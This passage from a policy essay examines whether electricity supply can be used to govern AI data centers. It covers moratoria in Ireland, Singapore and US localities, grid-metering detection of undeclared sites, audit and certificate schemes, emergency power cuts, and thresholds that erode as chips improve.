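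Data centers' share of Irish electricity still rose, to 22 percent in 2024. The rules didn't take away existing connections, and many data centers had contracts for much more power than they were using, so they could add servers for years without applying again. Some developers of new sites planned to connect to the gas network instead and generate their own electricity. A government that stops signing connection contracts may therefore wait years to see any effect on computing.

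In December 2025 the Irish regulator replaced its case-by-case approach with clearer conditions. New data centers must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, equal to the power they request, and make it available to the electricity market. They must also match 80 percent of their annual consumption with new renewable electricity from Ireland, but have several years to reach that level. These terms let a company build if it can afford a power plant and find the equipment, though it will probably take until the end of the decade to learn how many can.

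Singapore had more direct control because the state owns most of the land. From 2019 to January 2022, the government released no state land for data centers and held back new data centers on land it had already leased. Existing ones kept operating, as in Ireland. Data centers were using about 7 percent of the country's electricity, nearly all of which is generated from imported gas.

When Singapore's pause ended, the government made companies compete for a fixed amount of data center capacity. Applicants had to promise a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower, and officials also judged what each project would do for the economy. In July 2023 they awarded about 80 MW to four applicants: Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a joint bid by AirTrunk and ByteDance. This added less than 6 percent to the roughly 1,400 MW Singapore already had. A 2024 plan offered at least 300 MW more, and a second competition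 opened in December 2025 with at least 200 MW available.

Much of the demand moved to the Malaysian state of Johor, which is connected to Singapore by a causeway. Johor had about 10 MW of data centers in 2021 and well over 1 GW by 2024, counting projects that were planned or under construction. Cheaper land and electricity would have drawn some data centers there anyway, but Johor was also close enough to use Singapore's network connections, which made it an obvious choice for companies that couldn't build in Singapore. The pause was effective at limiting Singapore's own electricity use but did much less to limit the amount of computing in the region.

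### Counties, ballots and courts

Most American restrictions are local and limit land use rather than electricity. A county board can block a data center by refusing to rezone farmland or by temporarily not accepting applications, even if the utility has enough power. In September 2026, even Loudoun County, Virginia, the center of the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. At the state level, New York imposed a year-long pause broader than Abbott's in Texas, and Delaware enacted its own law in August.

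Hill County, south of Dallas, paused data center development in May after several developers had approached it within weeks. Commissioner Jim Holcomb said they were "coming faster than we can keep up with", and residents testified against them for hours (Insurance Journal, *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke*, 2026). The county dropped the pause after a developer sued for $100 million (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). Its legal position was weak because Texas counties generally have no zoning powers, and a rural county can hardly risk a judgment of that size. The city of San Marcos, which does have zoning powers, also adopted a moratorium.

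Developers have also gone to court elsewhere. In 2025 Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data center, and the landowners and developer sued. The township settled within weeks, and a campus of more than 1 GW for OpenAI and Oracle was then planned for the site. A state is harder to intimidate than a township with a few thousand residents. After Abbott's order, the industry's main trade group agreed to follow his guidelines, and a law firm set up a new association to lobby the legislature.

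Voters are more hostile to data centers than many local officials are. In November 2026, voters decided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These places were not typical, because residents seldom organize a ballot measure unless they are already angry about a project. But a developer can't assume that opposition in one place is unusual. It also can't get past a lost vote by waiting, as it could if the utility were still finishing a substation.

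Local opposition had already stopped some projects before 2026. By March 2025, Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, had counted $18 billion of blocked US projects and another $46 billion of delayed ones. The blocked projects amounted to about 0.75 GW if the total includes chips, at about $24 billion per gigawatt, or 1.5 GW if it covers only the buildings. Either amount is small next to the roughly 15 GW of AI chips in the United States by the end of 2025.

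A data center can still go ahead after a government blocks its application, so a rejection doesn't always mean lost capacity. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a proposed data center whose site had to become part of the city to get city water. The developer switched to a design that used much less water, kept the site outside the city limits, and won state approval for its electricity contract that December.

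A national moratorium would stop developers from moving to the next county or state. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt construction of AI data centers until Congress adopts safeguards. Unlike most local campaigners, they cited the dangers of AI and the loss of jobs as well as electricity bills. Congress has not passed the bill. If it did, companies could still send chips to Norway or Abu Dhabi, and they would have more reason to do so than under any county ban so far.

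## Whether electricity can serve as a lever for governing AI

The restrictions in Texas, Ireland and Singapore treated a site that trains leading AI models like any other large data center. A government that wanted to govern AI could instead make a grid connection depend on what the computers are for and how safely their owner runs them. Horn, in *Ulrik Horn's Shortform*, sees this as a chance for quick progress on AI safety. He describes himself as an expert on the grid, and points out that several agencies already regulate electricity heavily, that the military pays close attention to it, and that the grid already has the equipment to cut customers off.

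Some of Horn's other reasons are weaker. He puts electricity at about 25 percent of a data center's cost, but at the 1 GW site in the earlier example it made up only 23 percent even at double the usual price. Higher electricity prices give a government little influence over an owner who can absorb a doubling, while delay gives it much more. Horn also expects electricity rules to escape public attention, which is less plausible now that data centers have become an issue in local elections.

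### Electricity scored against chips

The table below adds electricity to Sastry and colleagues' ratings of chips. The ratings for electricity are judgments on the same scale.

| Property | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | High for large sites on the grid, lower for the rest |
| Excludable | High | Medium: a utility can cut off supply at any time, but substitutes exist |
| Quantifiable | High | High for megawatts, medium for computing |
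| Concentrated supply | High | Low nationally, high at any one site |

A large site's power and cooling equipment makes it easy to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that analysts can pick out substations, rows of backup generators and cooling units in satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimeters. Its two case studies, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, also found discrepancies between company announcements and the images. But the images don't show the number or type of chips inside, and in hot countries even the substation may be indoors. Outside trackers also miss a lot. Epoch AI estimated that the sites on its public map held about 15 percent of the AI computing delivered worldwide by November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

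A utility has better information because it meters every customer. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters. This helped the utility locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and it eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that similar methods could expose even small undeclared AI sites in the United States if those sites had their own meters. Finding sites that share a meter with a larger business would take physical inspections. In many scenarios, the number needed would be about the same as the 30,000 that US workplace-safety inspectors carry out each year. Parshall's analysis excludes sites that generate their own power.

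Electricity records could also help countries check on each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would use them to help find undeclared data centers. It argues that governments could share these records more readily than other intelligence because the records are less sensitive.

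Electricity's clearest advantage over chips as a lever is that a utility can cut off power years after a site opens, while an exporter can refuse a chip only before shipping it. But the country where the site stands controls the power. If American chips go to Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government can cut off their electricity and Washington can't. Electricity is also easier to replace than chips. A company can run the same servers on a turbine, a fuel cell or a neighboring state's grid, but it has few good alternatives if it can't buy Nvidia chips.

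Megawatts are easy to measure but give only a rough idea of computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers estimating the work a data center has done like this:

total operations = energy used by the chips × operations per unit of energy

An inspector can measure how much energy a site uses, but the amount of computing done per unit of energy varies with the chips' model, temperature and wear, and with how much of their power goes into moving data instead of calculating. In 2024 Meta's MTIA chip could perform up to 2.1 trillion operations per second for each watt and Nvidia's H100 up to 1.4 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). One site could therefore do 50% more computing than another that uses the same amount of electricity.

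Electricity's greatest weakness as a lever is that its supply is so dispersed. The United States has at least 12,000 power plants of 1 MW or more, by Parshall's count, while a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Developers usually have to deal with one utility at a given site, but they can look for sites in the territories of hundreds of utilities. The supply of large gas turbines is more concentrated, like that of chips, and three manufacturers hold 220 GW of orders. Restricting turbine sales to control AI would be reckless, though, because most of the turbines presumably go to power plants that serve everyone.

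This makes electricity a poor tool for denying computing to a rival country. It is more useful to a government that wants to monitor large sites on its own grid and keep some control over them after the chips have arrived.

### What a government could require

The mildest rule would make developers disclose a site's purpose when they apply for a connection. Besides the size and timing of the load, utilities could ask who owns the site, who will rent the computing, whether the site will train leading models or serve users, and whether backup generators could keep it running if its power were cut off. In the United States, state utility commissions could add these questions to the connection rules they oversee. FERC could do the same for the parts of the process under its authority, although it would have to explain how the answers relate to electricity.

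Québec has come closest to using electricity supply to govern computing. Its state-owned utility, Hydro-Québec, already treats customers differently according to what their computers do. It has a separate class for customers who devote at least 50 kilowatts to blockchain computing, such as cryptocurrency mining. It can reject an application that contains incorrect information, and it applies different charges if it discovers blockchain computing within five years at a connection requested for another purpose. This approach would be harder to apply to AI, because dangerous AI is harder to define than blockchain computing. A GPU can also switch between training a model and answering users' questions, whereas many mining machines can only do blockchain computing.

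Somebody would have to check the developer's answers. An electric utility is a poor choice, but utilities already rely on other people's inspections. In many places they won't permanently connect a new building until a local official has approved the wiring. They could likewise wait for a certificate from an agency that had audited a site's security, customer records and emergency shutdown plans. The legislature would have to give that agency the right to enter and inspect. North American power companies already follow mandatory cybersecurity standards, which FERC approves and regulators enforce through audits and spot checks. Those standards are a precedent for the method of enforcement, but they protect the grid and don't give anyone authority over AI models.

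A government could then make access to power conditional on passing the audit. The bluntest option is to refuse to connect sites that don't pass. It could instead give certified sites an earlier place in the connection queue, offer uncertified sites only interruptible service, or bar uncertified sites from expanding. Ireland and Singapore already attach conditions to new data centers. Singapore, where applicants compete for capacity, is the better model for AI because officials choosing among them can weigh factors unrelated to electricity. This works because capacity there is scarce and the government decides who gets it.

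An audit at the time of connection soon goes out of date, so the next possible rule is continuing reports. The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and waste heat every year. Counting the power for servers and networking but not cooling, that is enough for about 400 H100s:

500,000 W ÷ (700 W × 1.53 × 1.14) ≈ 410 chips

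The EU threshold therefore covers even smaller clusters than the November 2026 US rule on remote access, which starts at about 760 H100s. But the reports don't cover what the computers were doing. A separate law, the EU's AI Act, requires technical documentation from companies that provide general-purpose models. Legal analysts think this includes the models' known or estimated energy consumption, according to Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. A regulator interested in AI safety would want to connect the first law's records about buildings with the AI Act's records about models, to learn which buildings had trained which models. Outside Europe, Tanner and colleagues found few binding duties to disclose either kind of information.

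The most drastic measure is an emergency power cut. Grid operators already order these when supply runs short, and utilities carry them out. Texas cut more than 10,000 MW of demand during the February 2021 winter storm. Californian utilities shut off lines that might start wildfires, and Kazakhstan has cut off cryptocurrency miners to protect its grid. Hydro-Québec has the most specific terms, which let it tell blockchain customers, with two hours' notice, to drop to 5 percent of their recent peak for up to 300 hours a year.

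All of these powers exist to protect the grid or prevent physical harm. Horn suggests that governments could require an off switch to protect the grid and have it available for governing AI too. That might get the switch installed, but an owner could go to court the first time an official used it for a purpose not in the law. A law that openly stated its AI purpose would be harder to challenge. It could name the officials who may order a cutoff, the evidence they need and how long the cutoff can last before a court reviews it.

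Cutting the power is also a cruder way to stop a model than ordering the developer to stop it. Masley, a blogger who writes about data centers and AI safety, mentions that the US government has already ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models because of their cybersecurity capabilities. A power cut would matter mainly if the developer refused or had lost control of the system. Even then, it would stop only the computers at that site. A copy of the model elsewhere could keep running, and running a finished model takes far less power than training it.

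### Faster power as a reward

Governments can also offer a quick connection in return for safety measures. If the 1 GW site in the earlier example already has its chips, a year's delay costs the owner about $3.6 billion. The owner should therefore accept any conditions that cost less than that if accepting them lets the site open a year sooner.

The US government tried a version of this in January 2025. In his last week in office, President Joe Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites to lease to builders of AI data centers. Developers would pay the full cost and bring enough new clean power to match their demand. They would also have to meet security standards and assess how the models they developed there could affect national security.

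President Donald Trump revoked the order that July, before anyone could have built a data center under it. His replacement order still offered federal land and faster environmental reviews to AI data centers that needed more than 100 MW, but dropped the clean-power and model-assessment requirements. Developers who might have accepted those requirements to build faster could now seek similar help without them. A reward gives a government leverage only if companies can't get something similar without such conditions, either from a later president or from another state.

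The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed giving AI developers quick permits for data centers in exchange for better security. It argues that developers can't defend their models against the most capable foreign hackers on their own, and that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Society also has more at stake than the company does, because thieves could use a stolen model without paying for the data center that trained it. Many of the necessary protections have to be built into the data center itself, so construction is a good time to require them, and a developer waiting for permits has a strong reason to agree.

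In *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic asks the federal government for leases on military and Energy Department land, which would avoid state and local zoning, and for one broad environmental review to cover many data centers. It also wants the Energy Department to join transmission projects so that they can skip lengthy state reviews, and it suggests that the government could require a grid connection where national security demands one. Anthropic believes the executive branch could do all this without new laws. The company stands to gain from these measures, but its list is useful because the government could attach conditions to several of them.

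Some of these favors are worth less than they seem. Federal land doesn't shorten the wait for a transformer or a gas turbine, so a developer could accept the conditions and still open late. Rewards also work best during a shortage. If on-site power plants become easy to buy, companies will have less reason to accept conditions in return for a grid connection.

The government could also favor some kinds of AI work over others. The Institute for Progress suggests that officials who want to keep AI development in the country might reserve scarce American power for training and let companies run finished models abroad. Officials worried about dangerous new models might prefer the reverse. Either policy would require officials to know what each site was doing and to keep checking after it opened.

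### Why a megawatt threshold ages

Most of these rules would apply only above some size, and megawatts are the obvious unit because every connection request states them. But at the 40 percent yearly gain in chip efficiency that Epoch AI reports, the same power runs 2.7 times as much computing after three years:

1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2.7

Suppose a law requires reports from every site above 100 MW, enough for about 57,000 H100s when the law passes.

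| Years since the law passed | Computing at 100 MW, in H100-equivalents | Threshold that would still catch 57,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57,000 | 100 MW |
| 1 | 80,000 | 71 MW |
| 2 | 112,000 | 51 MW |
| 3 | 156,000 | 36 MW |

EPRI assumes that efficiency will improve by 33 to 52 percent a year. At those rates, the same amount of power would support 2.4 to 3.5 times as much computing after three years. A legislature could write a law that lowers a power threshold by 29 percent a year, but it would be guessing how efficient future chips will be. A threshold in operations per second avoids this problem.

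Improvements in software would also weaken a threshold based on electricity. The Institute for Progress estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for three years, the same amount of computing could train a model that would have needed 27 times as much when the law passed, and a 100 MW site would also have 2.7 times as much computing available. Software improvements would weaken a chip-based threshold just as much.

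The computing needed to run an AI agent, which carries out long tasks on its own, is also falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If computing per megawatt also rose by 40 percent, each megawatt could support about 2.5 times as many.

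A fixed threshold still covers the leading companies, because the largest sites have been growing faster than chips have been improving, but it misses the companies that trail them. Three years after the law passes, a developer with 50 MW could have more computing than the smallest site the law originally covered. This is a minor flaw if the law is meant to monitor the few companies training the most advanced models, but a serious one if it is meant to cover everyone who can train a model as good as today's best.

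Starting with a much lower threshold would postpone the problem, but it would cover many irrelevant buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a rule for data centers above 5 MW and warns that it would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, including some that run governments' classified networks. It cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen a good deal since, but many sites above 5 MW still contain few or no AI chips.

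The rule would also have to specify whether it counts a site's connection capacity or its average use. AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a 120 MW site could be above a 100 MW threshold for connections but below the same threshold for average use. Counting the connection is safer because the owner can raise the site's use later without asking permission. The rule should also add together sites that share a workload, as the US export rule on remote access does.

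Total power use doesn't reveal whether a site is training a model, serving users or doing something unrelated to AI, but the pattern of use over time might. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues that found training can be distinguished from inference by the rhythm of power use at a facility's meter. That would be a valuable check on what owners report, though it would probably be harder at sites with large batteries, which developers install to smooth out these fluctuations. Meter readings also can't identify the customer. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* points out that even after a data center opens, outsiders often don't know who is using the computing inside.

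Electricity demand would therefore work best as a way to decide which facilities to examine more closely. Regulators could require owners who request a grid connection above a fairly low limit to report the number and type of their chips, and could then base the stricter rules on computing instead of electricity.

### Objections and replies

The Institute for Progress considers on-site generation the fastest way to power large American data centers, which would make it harder to govern them through the grid. A site that doesn't need the grid has no reason to accept a utility's conditions, and strict conditions could push more developers to generate their own power. Governments still have some control, because large private plants need fuel and usually air permits. Texas used air permits to stop off-grid data centers in September 2026. But permits depend on where the plant is. TechSpot reports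 that xAI powered its second Memphis data center with turbines just across the border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. To cover sites both on and off the grid, a law would have to apply to the data center itself rather than to its power supply.

The most serious problem for state and local rules is that AI companies can relocate. Masley argues that they seldom fight local opposition and instead go somewhere else. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a state that banned data centers for a year would delay AI progress by only 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked sites moved. The estimate can only be rough, but the basic point is sound. Masley thinks only a national moratorium combined with strong export controls would slow AI much.

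Masley's argument is weaker against rules that aren't meant to slow anything down. Filling in a form costs a developer much less than moving a project and starting again in another connection queue. He also estimates that companies train their leading models at perhaps a dozen campuses, which would make it easier for a national government to inspect the most important sites and harder for a company to move one unnoticed.

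Cutting power to a whole site could also hurt people unconnected to the AI system. A cloud data center may serve hospitals, banks and phone companies alongside AI developers. Governments could require owners to classify their work in advance as critical or interruptible. Owners have already been learning to do this to help the grid. In the 2025 Phoenix trial, the operator slowed less urgent jobs and sent users' queries to other regions. EPRI is running further demonstrations with more than twenty utilities and large data center companies, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). In those tests, however, the operator picks which jobs to stop. To stop one particular model, an official would need the operator's help or would have to shut down everything on the same power supply. The risk to others is smallest at a campus devoted to training, where the owner would mostly lose money and time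 from a sudden cut.

Utilities also have a legal duty to serve customers without unfair discrimination, because most customers can't switch to another utility. That duty was one reason FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off certain new large loads first. Regulators let utilities treat groups of customers differently when those groups impose different costs or risks on the grid. These groups can be as specific as Hydro-Québec's class for blockchain customers. But an AI developer with a dangerous model doesn't necessarily strain the grid more than one with a safe model. A utility commission would therefore have trouble justifying different treatment under ordinary electricity law, and a legislature would probably have to authorize it explicitly.

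A government could abuse this authority by punishing a company that criticized it, favoring a friendly competitor or using customer records for surveillance. The Texas governor's letters showed how much discretion officials can have. Published criteria, time limits and court review would reduce the danger but would slow action in an emergency. Governments that require disclosure could collect customer lists only from the largest sites and keep them confidential.

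Masley also worries that voters may come to see a ban on data centers as the toughest position on AI, and that politicians who have supported one may feel no need to regulate the models. Restrictions on new sites could then make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while the largest training runs continued. He isn't confident about this, and a legislature can pass both kinds of law. Still, it is a good reason to judge an electricity rule by its effect on the riskiest AI work rather than by how much construction it stops.

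Finally, utilities know very little about AI, and their engineers have no special ability to judge whether a model could help someone attack a bank. Under the certificate system they wouldn't have to, just as a utility doesn't have to inspect a building's wiring before connecting it. The agency that issues the certificates would do that work, and it would need enough inspectors who understand both data centers and AI models to avoid delaying data centers further.
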